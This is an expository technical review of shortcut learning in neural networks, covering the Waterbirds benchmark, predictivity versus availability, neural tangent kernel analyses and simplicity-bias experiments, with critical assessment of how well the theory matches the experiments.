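# What determines whether a neural network learns a shortcut or the intended feature: theory, predictions and tests

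## Shortcut and core features, and what a theory has to explain

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system solves its training task with a cue that its designers did not intend, and the cue stops working once conditions change. Most research on it concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that turn an input, such as a photograph, into a score for each possible label. Training sets those weights using labelled examples. Often, several cues in the examples would each give the right label for all or nearly all of them. Which cues the trained network follows depends on the data, the network's structure and the training procedure.

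### Waterbirds and the basic terms

The usual test case is an image dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of open water or forest. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

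The kind of bird is the *core feature* here, because it determines the label and the designers intend the network to use it. The background is the *shortcut feature*, because it correlates with the label in training but isn't part of the intended rule. Many papers write "spurious feature" instead. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that such correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. Which feature is core depends on the purpose of the classification. An ecologist sorting the same pictures by habitat would call the background the core feature.

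Training images in which bird and background agree form the *majority group*, and the rest form the *minority group*. (Published results usually split each group by type of bird, which makes four groups.) The *agreement rate* q is the majority group's share of the training set, which is 0.95 in Waterbirds, and the minority group's share is 1 − q. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it gives the right training label when used alone, which is 100% for the bird and 95% for the background. Predictivity is separate from *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

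Take 1,000 images, half of them waterbirds, at q = 0.95:

| Group | Images | Correct using background only | Correct using bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| Landbird on land (majority) | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 (100%) |

The background rule would score 95% on new images with the same mixture, even though it gets every minority image wrong. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the network classifies least accurately, usually a minority one. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

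Real networks fall somewhere in between. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, until it labelled every training image correctly. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. Newer networks do better. *$A^2$* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies for DINOv2, a family of image networks pretrained without labels, that rise from 72.7% for a version with 21 million parameters to 92.8% for one with 1.1 billion. The problem persists on a harder variant of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, where *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 81.4% and 85.4% for two versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, after further ordinary training on the task.

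### How training works

Write the label as y = +1 for a waterbird and y = −1 for a landbird. For an image x the network outputs a number f(x), whose sign is the predicted label and whose size expresses confidence. The product m = y·f(x) is the *margin*: how far the image lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, and negative if the prediction is wrong. The standard measure of error is the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy:

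$$\ell(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

When the margin m is 0, the network favors neither class and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2 the loss is 0.13, and at −2 it is 2.13. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but never reaches zero.

Training uses gradient descent to minimize the average of this loss over all training images, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Starting from random or pretrained weights, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of images at each step. The procedure doesn't distinguish between weight changes that lower the average loss by using the bird and those that lower it by using the background.

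*Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the best output for a model that has access only to the shortcut. It is a score of size log(q/(1 − q)), with the sign that the shortcut indicates. At q = 0.95, the score has size 2.94, and the background alone reduces the average loss by more than two thirds, from 0.69 to 0.20. About three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the minority group, which is 5% of the data. Each image in this group has a margin of −2.94 and a loss of 3.0.

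Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss further by going beyond the background rule. The network can correct the 50 wrong answers in the table by learning to recognize the bird, or by keeping the background rule and memorizing those 50 pictures. Both give 100% training accuracy, but only the first helps the network classify a new waterbird in a forest.

### Data without counterexamples, and data with a few

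Suppose first that q = 1, so that every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Bird and background then predict the training labels equally well, and no amount of such data can separate them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of this case. A small network was trained to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions. Once the shapes moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance.

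The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes the general argument that if several cues fit the training set perfectly, no method can guarantee success without further information, because whoever chooses the real task afterwards can always pick a cue the network did not learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same situation as a set of near-optimal predictors, some of which generalize badly in new domains. The learner's *inductive bias* determines which of these predictors it learns, where inductive bias means every assumption built into its architecture and training that favours some solutions over others. When q = 1, a theory of shortcut learning is therefore entirely a theory of inductive bias.

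When q is below 1, the training set contains counterexamples to the background rule, such as waterbirds in forests. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the bird determines the label in Waterbirds, so the background adds no information once the bird is known. The best possible predictor on the training distribution therefore ignores the background, and it remains the best after the backgrounds change. Ordinary training is meant to find this predictor but does not.

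*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows how odd this is with a dataset of two numbers per example. The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1. The shortcut is +B or −B and usually has the label's sign. A linear classifier with weights w_c and w_s then has a margin of w_c + B·w_s on the majority group and w_c − B·w_s on the minority group. When some linear rule fits all the data, long training with the logistic loss drives a linear classifier towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Any nonzero w_s lowers one of the two margins, so w_c has to grow to compensate. The smallest solution is therefore w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, which ignores the shortcut whether q is 0.6 or 0.999.

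Yet in the same 2020 paper, Nagarajan and colleagues attached a two-valued shortcut to images of handwritten digits and found that this type of classifier became steadily less accurate on data with the shortcut reversed as q rose from 0.5 to 1. Two explanations for shortcut learning already existed. In one, the core feature is noisy, so the shortcut supplies information that the core feature lacks. In the other, both features predict the label perfectly, and the network relies on the shortcut because of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions when complex ones would do as well. Neither explanation covers the case where the core feature is simple and fully predictive but the shortcut is sometimes wrong.

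### When using the shortcut is the right answer

The noisy case still matters as a baseline, because it shows that the most accurate rule for the training data can rely on the shortcut. Suppose photographs are so blurred that the bird gives the right label only 90% of the time, while the background gives it 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent within each class. When bird and background conflict, the background is about twice as likely to be right, so the most accurate rule follows the background in every conflict. A network that learned this rule would fail badly once the backgrounds changed.

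When features are graded, the best classifier uses both the shortcut and the core feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) generates data in which each feature varies around a positive or negative mean, depending on the label, with a variance of 1. If the means have sizes μ_s for the shortcut and μ_c for the core feature, and the noise in the two is independent, the best linear rule weights the shortcut and the core feature in the ratio μ_s to μ_c. Combining a core feature with 90% predictivity and a shortcut with 85% then gives about 95% accuracy, about five points more than using the core feature alone. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) derives the same weights for majority images in a similar model and shows that the shortcut's weight changes sign for minority images, so no single linear rule is best for both groups.

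Even without noise in the core features, removing a shortcut can lower the error for some groups and raise it for others. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows this for linear regression in which the core features determine the target exactly but there are too few training examples to determine all the weights.

Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the trained network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier for the same data. A theory has to explain this difference. In Waterbirds, if we accept that the bird determines the label, the optimal reliance on the background is zero, so any reliance on it is excess.

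### How to measure reliance

A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but a network may not learn it. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, separates the attributes that correlate with the label from those that a trained model exploits, which can be a much smaller set. *Reliance* is how much a trained network's predictions follow the shortcut or core feature when the two are made to disagree.

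The direct way to measure it is to present conflicting probes. Hermann and colleagues use n = 900 artificial inputs spread evenly over all combinations of shortcut value z_s and core value z_c, record the network's decision ŷ (1 or 0) for each, and compute

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

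The score is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Accuracy on the Waterbirds minority group is a cruder version of the same idea, because a group can also score badly when its birds are hard to recognize. *SpurLens* (2025) found large gaps on Waterbirds in every multimodal language model it examined. It adds that such models may make mistakes because the images look pasted together, rather than because of the background.

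Shuffling a feature can show whether a network depends on it, without test examples designed to make features conflict. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) replace one feature in each test example with a value drawn at random from the whole dataset, which breaks its link to the label, and leave the other features unchanged. In a balanced two-class task, accuracy drops to 50% if the network depends only on the shuffled feature. If neither the accuracy nor the scores change, the network is ignoring that feature.

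*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) blanked out either the foreground or the background in 1,000 Waterbirds test images. With only the background regions visible, its classifier was right on more than 90% of the images in each majority group and on 30.3% and 34.5% in the two minority groups, as expected if it relied on habitat. With only the foreground visible, its accuracy averaged 84.1%. This foreground result complicates the claim that the optimum is zero, because the bird may determine the label for an ornithologist but still be a noisy signal for a particular network. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the model itself selected the foreground regions and half-blank images are unusual.

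Decoding tests which features a network represents internally. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) freeze a network and train a linear classifier to recover a feature, such as colour or shape, from the activations of one internal layer. High accuracy means that the layer represents the feature, but the network's output may not depend on it. In their experiments, colour was perfectly decodable even from untrained networks.

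### Early history and the candidate causes

The problem is older than neural networks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions, until investigators found that he read the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an image classifier that recognized horses mainly by a source tag on the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) collected many more machine learning examples, including networks that failed to recognize cows away from grass, and a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray and combined this information with that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. They treated these cases as one phenomenon and defined a shortcut as a decision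 rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Work on the subject is still published under several names, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) aims to unify.

Geirhos and colleagues also argued that how easy a feature is to learn depends on the training data, architecture, loss function and optimization method together, not on the feature alone. These factors can be grouped into three families: training data, architecture and training procedure. The training procedure includes the loss function and optimization method, as well as regularization (penalties or limits that keep a network from fitting its data too closely), the length of training and any pretraining.

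Which feature a network learns depends on the agreement rate, the number of examples, and how available and simple each feature is in the data. Architecture can rule out a shortcut. The network that sorted stars from moons by position was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image and, according to Geirhos and colleagues, could not have taken that shortcut. In theory, batch size can also affect which feature is learned. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves, within its own formal model, that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while descent on small random batches favours core features.

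## How strongly each feature shows in the input

Two features can predict the label equally well and still differ in how easily a network extracts them. A lake that fills a photograph covers tens of thousands of pixels, while the gull in front of it may cover a few hundred. Hermann and colleagues define a feature's availability as whatever makes a network more likely to use it than the statistics of the data would justify. On its own, that definition is circular, because overuse of a feature would be both the evidence for its availability and what availability is meant to explain. To avoid this, they build datasets in which they set each feature's availability in advance, then check whether networks rely more on the features that are more available.

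### The data generator

Each example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and two hidden numbers: a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c. Both come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose centre depends on the label:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\,\mu_s \\ y\,\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma \\ \sigma & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

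The best guess of the label from one feature alone is that feature's sign, so the feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, which is ½(1 + erf(μ/√2)). A mean μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and 1.04 gives 0.85. The correlation between the two features' noise within a class is σ.

The generator then turns the two numbers into an input with d coordinates. Each feature gets its own random direction, a vector w of length 1, and its own *amplification* a:

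$$x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c$$

Amplifying a feature by a factor a, whether by making its value larger or by repeating it, does not change its predictivity, because anyone who knew the feature's direction could read off the value and divide by a. Copying a value into k positions multiplies the length of its vector by √k, so copying it into four positions is equivalent to doubling it.

The second way to vary availability is *nesting*. Before adding the two vectors, the generator can pass either of them through several layers of a random network. Each layer mixes the coordinates and applies an S-shaped function (tanh) to them. The feature's value can still be recovered, but each layer makes the calculation needed more complicated.

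The outcome measure, shortcut bias, is based on a comparison with the optimal classifier, which comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The classifier's weights on z_s and z_c are proportional to μ_s − σμ_c and μ_c − σμ_s. In the main experiments, σ is 0.6. When predictivity is 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, the weights are 0.27 and 0.66, so the optimal classifier gives the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the core feature. Its reliance score is about −0.67, on a scale where −1 means following only the core feature.

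A network can therefore have a positive shortcut bias without using the shortcut more than the core feature. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, it uses the shortcut more only when the bias exceeds 0.67.

### Amplification against predictivity

For their 2023 experiments, Hermann and colleagues generated 3,200 training examples with 100 coordinates each, setting core predictivity to 0.9 and using no nesting. Their standard network had eight fully connected layers of 128 units with the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. They trained it for 100 passes through the data, using mean squared error (the average squared difference between output and label) instead of the logistic loss. They averaged the results over 10 runs.

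When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. The optimal classifier treats the two features equally here, so any positive bias means the network relies on the shortcut more than its predictivity warrants. When the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature, enough amplification still produced a positive bias. The pattern also held when the noise correlation was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6.

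They conclude that availability can override predictivity. This is clearly right in that amplification carries no information about the label yet pulls networks away from the best rule. Whether the networks follow the shortcut more than the core feature depends on the size of the bias. The one network whose decision boundary they display has a bias of 0.53. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, this bias would leave its reliance at about −0.14, slightly in favour of the core feature.

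Two further experiments varied the network. In the first, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, and the bias rose with depth. The second compared activation functions in a network of depth 2, with the two features equally predictive and the shortcut amplified 32 times as much as the core feature. ReLU and tanh both produced more bias than a linear activation, which passes values through unchanged. The same contrast appeared in networks with a single hidden layer, where only the linear ones stayed fairly close to the optimum across a grid of amplifications and predictivities.

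A linear network could escape the bias because a weight 64 times smaller exactly cancels a shortcut that is 64 times too large. The optimal rule is therefore available at every amplification, and least-squares fitting finds it if training runs for long enough. A ReLU network can also shrink the weight and represent the same rule, so we still need to explain why training doesn't lead it there.

Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. With both features equally amplified, networks were biased towards the shortcut when it was only lightly scrambled and the core feature passed through several more layers of scrambling. This experiment had only three runs per setting.

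### From vectors to pictures

The closest equivalent of amplification in an image is size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in an image, with the circle's colour encoding the shortcut value and the square's colour encoding the core value, and trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, from random weights. When the two colours were equally predictive, the shortcut bias grew as the circle grew from one to five times the square's area. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the bias remained even if the circle's colour was less predictive. By the square-root rule, having four times as many pixels is equivalent to doubling the scale, far less than the ratios of 32 and 64 in the experiments on depth and activation.

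This could help to explain why networks rely on the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which usually cover more of the picture than the birds do. To test the idea on photographs, researchers trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 Waterbirds images, holding the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell on those where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than for an optimal classifier. The same happened on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, when the task was to predict the label "Attractive" and the other feature was whether the person was smiling.

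They infer that the background and the smile must be more available than the core features, since predictivity can't explain the difference. This brings back the circularity that the synthetic data avoided. Another possible explanation is that the optimal classifier is given the type of bird, while a network trained from scratch on 1,200 photographs must infer it from the image and will often be uncertain. Some reliance on the background may therefore be sensible, as it was with the blurred photographs. The CelebA result is even harder to interpret, because attractiveness is a human judgement that smiling may have influenced, in which case smiling would be part of the intended rule.

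Their next experiment gives better evidence because they changed the photographs and measured how reliance changed. They made the bird larger or smaller, cut out between one and eight cells of a 3 × 3 grid around it, turned the background grey, blurred it, or covered it with two kinds of noise. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. Enlarging the bird or altering the background in any of these ways made the networks more accurate on birds in conflicting images. Maps of the pixels that influenced the decision were consistent with this result, with influential pixels mostly in the background when the bird was small and mostly on the bird when it was large.

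The changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hermann and colleagues froze this network and trained only a new final layer, so the changes must have altered how easily that layer could use features the network already computed. They report that pretraining helped overall.

These manipulations don't isolate availability as cleanly as the synthetic data do. Heavily blurring a lake makes it less available, but may also make it harder to tell from a forest, and so less predictive. Enlarging the bird also adds detail that the network can use to identify it. Turning the background grey is probably the cleanest test, because it leaves the bird unchanged and preserves most of the scene's shapes.

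### Availability before training

An independent measure of availability would remove the circularity in natural images. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found a candidate in how easily a feature can be decoded from an untrained network. They made images of objects with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In the upper layers of two untrained convolutional networks, colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture.

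They then trained the networks on images in which two of these features always occurred together, so that either would give the label. After training, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture. The order before training had correctly indicated which feature would dominate. In some layers the non-dominant feature became less decodable than before training, even though it predicted every label.

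In another experiment, they measured reliance directly, using strings of 32 bits as inputs. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 bits. The hard feature, in the other 16, required an exclusive-or calculation, in which the meaning of one bit depends on another. They kept the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's from 0.5 to 1. When the easy feature's predictivity was 0.8, the network already relied more on it, although the hard feature predicted the label better. The easy feature had again been more decodable before training.

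Those networks saw only 256 training examples, and later work suggests that the number matters. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses the same definitions of predictivity and availability. Each feature is again a string of bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn and therefore less available. In the two-feature experiment, one feature had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 0.5 to 1 in predictivity. With 80,000 or more training examples, both fully connected networks and Transformers learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination.

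The preference for an easier but less reliable feature can disappear with enough data, at least when the network can learn the harder feature. Paren varied the features' complexity but not their amplification, so it is unclear whether more data would also remove the bias towards a larger feature.

### The neural tangent kernel

To explain why nonlinear networks fall short of a rule they could represent, Hermann and colleagues use the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). Consider one step of gradient descent on a single training example x′. It changes the weights slightly, and this changes the network's output on every other input x too. For a small step, the change at x is proportional to

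$$k(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

where ∇_w f(x) lists how much a small change in each weight would alter the output at x. This function k is the NTK. It is large when the outputs for two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so that learning about one input also teaches the network about the other.

The kernel normally changes as the weights change, but in a very wide network each weight barely moves, so the kernel stays almost constant throughout training. The network then behaves like kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Researchers can therefore calculate what the network learns without following its individual weights.

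The calculation breaks the learned function into *eigenfunctions*. An eigenfunction φ is a pattern over the inputs that keeps its shape when the kernel averages it over the data distribution p, and only changes in size:

$$\int k(x, x')\,\phi(x')\,p(x')\,dx' = \lambda\,\phi(x)$$

The factor λ is the eigenfunction's *eigenvalue*. With squared error, the part of the training error along an eigenfunction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*). So a pattern with a tenfold larger eigenvalue is learned ten times as fast.

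### The theorems on linear and ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues apply this to their own generator without nesting. In the input, one class is centred on m = (a_s μ_s, a_c μ_c) and the other on −m. They assume each class is packed tightly around its centre, so an average over the class is the value at the centre.

For a linear network the kernel is the dot product x·x′. It has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, m·x/‖m‖², and the eigenvalue is ‖m‖². For a two-layer ReLU network they use the kernel

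$$k(x,x') = \|x\|\,\|x'\|\,h(u), \qquad h(u) = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(u(\pi - \arccos u) + \sqrt{1-u^2}\right)$$

where u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. To make the calculation manageable, they replace h(u) with the quadratic 0.265(1 + u)², which has a similar curve. The new kernel has two eigenfunctions. One changes sign when the input does, as a linear function would, and the other stays the same. Their eigenvalues are equal, so the argument doesn't depend on the network learning one of them sooner.

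The next step measures how much the prediction depends on each feature. It multiplies the shortcut's amplification by b_s and the core feature's by b_c, then calculates the new prediction function with the eigenfunctions held fixed. The *alignment* γ compares the shapes of the new and old functions, and equals 1 if they differ only by a constant factor. The network's sensitivity to a feature is a derivative of γ with respect to that feature's multiplier, taken at b_s = b_c = 1. A network counts as biased towards availability if it is more sensitive to the more amplified feature.

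A linear network has one eigenfunction, so changing the multipliers can only scale the prediction. The alignment stays at 1, so every derivative is zero and the network has no availability bias by this measure.

In a ReLU network, the multipliers change the balance between the two eigenfunctions. That balance depends only on the angle θ between the old class centre and the rescaled one, and for small changes

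$$\gamma \approx 1 - \frac{\theta^8}{512}$$

A small increase in either multiplier turns the class centre by the same angle, to a first approximation. The first eight derivatives are therefore the same for both features. They differ only in the ninth, where the difference in sensitivity is

$$|\zeta_s| - |\zeta_c| = \frac{5670}{\|m\|^{18}}\,(a_s a_c \mu_s \mu_c)^8\,\left(a_s^2\mu_s^2 - a_c^2\mu_c^2\right)$$

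Everything before the last bracket is positive. Whether the network is biased towards the more available feature therefore depends on the sign of

$$\left(a_s^2\mu_s^2 - a_c^2\mu_c^2\right)(a_s - a_c)$$

If the features are equally predictive (μ_s = μ_c), the two brackets always have the same sign. The bias then favours the more amplified feature, however small the difference in amplification.

Now take a core predictivity of 0.90 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, so that μ_c ≈ 1.28 and μ_s ≈ 1.04. Set a_c = 1. If a_s = 1.2, the first bracket is about 1.55 − 1.64 = −0.10 and the second is +0.2. Their product is negative, which means that the network is more sensitive to the core feature although the shortcut is more available. If a_s = 1.3, the first bracket is about 1.82 − 1.64 = +0.17, and the product is positive. The sign flips at a_s = μ_c/μ_s ≈ 1.24. The threshold rises as the shortcut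 becomes less predictive:

| Shortcut predictivity | μ_s | Amplification ratio at which the shortcut takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.06 |

### Does the theory match the experiments?

The theory and the experiments agree that nonlinear networks favour the amplified feature more than linear ones do, and that amplification can outweigh a difference in predictivity. The thresholds are harder to compare, because Hermann and colleagues display the measured bias as a heat map and don't report the ratio at which it crosses zero for any predictivity. The ratios they single out for fully connected networks, 32 and 64, are so far above 1.24 that a bias there would fit almost any threshold. Even a zero on the heat map wouldn't mark the same point as a zero in the formula, since the map shows reliance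 relative to the optimal classifier, and the formula compares the two features with each other.

The formula becomes implausible at large amplification ratios. When the shortcut is amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the formula predicts that the network will rely mainly on the shortcut whenever the shortcut's predictivity exceeds about 0.508. Just above that threshold, such a network would get almost half its training labels wrong, even though the same input contains a feature that is 90% accurate. Some networks might do this early in training, but it is hard to believe that they still would after 100 passes through the data.

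The likely cause is the assumption that each class is packed tightly around its centre. In the generator, a feature is unreliable because some of its values spread far enough to land on the wrong side of zero. As the spread shrinks towards zero, those errors vanish and both features become perfectly predictive, whatever their means. The formula reflects this, since each mean appears in it only multiplied by the amplification, so it compares how far apart the two classes lie along each feature's direction. Lim and colleagues call the small-covariance assumption "somewhat risky" because real data are scattered.

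Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting kernel regression to 50 examples with a small, nonzero spread. The signs followed the same trend as in the theory, with both the quadratic and the original function h. However, the standard deviation was 0.01 and the smallest class mean was 0.1, so even the weaker feature was ten standard deviations from the decision boundary and would almost never give a wrong label. The check supports using the quadratic, but it doesn't cover the important case, in which the shortcut is sometimes wrong.

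The ninth derivative comes partly from the quadratic. The same expansion with the original h has θ⁶ in place of θ⁸, which moves the difference to the seventh derivative and leaves its sign unchanged. (The function h is itself incomplete, because it covers only the output layer's weights. Training the hidden layer adds a second term to the kernel.) The small size of the effect is a more serious weakness. When two features start with equal a and μ, amplifying one by 10% lowers the alignment by less than one part in ten trillion, and amplifying it 64-fold lowers the alignment only to 0.9996. The alignment measure does not account for a shortcut bias as large as 0.53.

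Written in terms of the hidden values, the linear network's prediction is proportional to a_s²μ_s z_s + a_c²μ_c z_c. If the features are equally predictive and the shortcut is twice as amplified, the shortcut gets four times the weight. On the probes from the experiments, this rule would have a shortcut bias of 0.75, yet the linear theorem classes it as unbiased because the theorem's sensitivity measure is zero for this rule. The linear networks in the experiments did better because their training data were spread around the class centres, which the theory leaves out. This spread gave least-squares fitting enough information to find the optimal weights and cancel the amplification.

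The experimental finding therefore depends little on the theorem. Amplification biases nonlinear networks in controlled data, and the picture experiments suggest the same. A direct test of the threshold would be to train very wide two-layer ReLU networks on two features with predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, at amplification ratios between 1 and 2, and record where the features have equal influence.

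## How simple each feature is, and how much data there is

A feature can show strongly in the input and still be hard to extract because the rule for reading it is complicated. A network may need little more than the average colour to tell water from forest, but to tell a gull from a sparrow it needs some combination of outline, bill and feet that changes with the bird's pose. Researchers usually cite simplicity bias to explain why networks rely on the background, but they can't use it to make predictions until they define "simple" well enough to rank features in advance. They use several definitions, which don't always give the same ranking.

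### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. Each of their features is a single number. In a *linear* feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, the two classes occupy k alternating intervals, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. Each cut is one linear piece, so a 5-slab feature has a complexity of four and a 7-slab feature has a complexity of six.

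In 2020 experiments, researchers combined one simple feature with 49 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly, and rotated the data so that no input coordinate lined up with a single feature. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on this data, then shuffled one set of features at a time. A network scored 1 if it ranked every positive example above every negative one, and 0.5 if it did no better than chance. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the score to 0.5. Shuffling all the complex features together left it at 1.00 and hardly changed the networks' raw outputs. The results were the same with 249 complex features.

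The networks could learn the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple one, the same networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples. Relative complexity determined which features the networks used, since they ignored 5-slab features next to a linear one but relied entirely on a 5-slab feature next to 7-slab ones.

Shah and colleagues found the same with pictures that had a handwritten zero or one in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. But when GoogLeNet and three other image networks were trained on the combined pictures, they used only the digit. Calling the digit simpler extends the definition by analogy, because nobody counted the linear pieces needed to separate cars from trucks. Digits also have higher contrast than photographs, so availability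 in the sense of amplification may have contributed.

They also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Each example has a linear coordinate, a 3-slab coordinate and d − 2 noise coordinates. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are about √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, ignoring logarithms, and the slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values. The formula for the linear weights suggests that this happens because, when d is large, those weights alone bring every margin close to 1, which leaves almost no loss for the slab coordinate to reduce.

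That proof covers only the start of training, on data where both features predict the label perfectly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the theory to a core feature that requires computing an exclusive-or. The simpler shortcut competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it, and is guaranteed to dominate when it is maximally correlated with the label.

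In one experiment in their 2020 paper, Shah and colleagues made the simple, linear feature less reliable than the complex ones. They moved 10% of the examples into the gap around zero, where position on the linear feature gives no information about the label. This reduced the feature's predictivity to 95%, while the 7-slab features had 100%. They then trained six fully connected networks, tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Accuracy on new data was between 94.0% and 94.9%. It stayed there when they shuffled every slab feature, but fell to 50% when they shuffled the linear feature.

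But training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%. The noisy feature can't account for accuracy that high, and the networks didn't use the slab features, so the networks must have memorized most of the ambiguous examples. This is the same outcome as keeping the background rule in Waterbirds and memorizing the exceptions.

### Share of parameter space

Linear pieces are easy to count when the inputs are points on a line, but it isn't clear how to count them for a feature such as a bird in an image. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, instead draw all of a network's weights at random, without training, and record which function it computes. A function's share of parameter space, P(f), is the probability of getting it this way.

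Their main network had seven binary inputs and one binary output. With 128 possible inputs, each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They sampled up to ten billion weight settings and estimated that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could shorten their strings. For example, the function that copies the last input bit has the string 010101... when the inputs are in numerical order.

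The theory behind this uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers substitute an estimate K(f), here from Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts the new patterns in a string as it reads along. The bound is

$$P(f) \le 2^{-\alpha K(f) + \beta}$$

where α and β depend on the network but not on the function. If α is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling on P(f) about a thousandfold. It is only a ceiling, so a function can be simple and still be rare.

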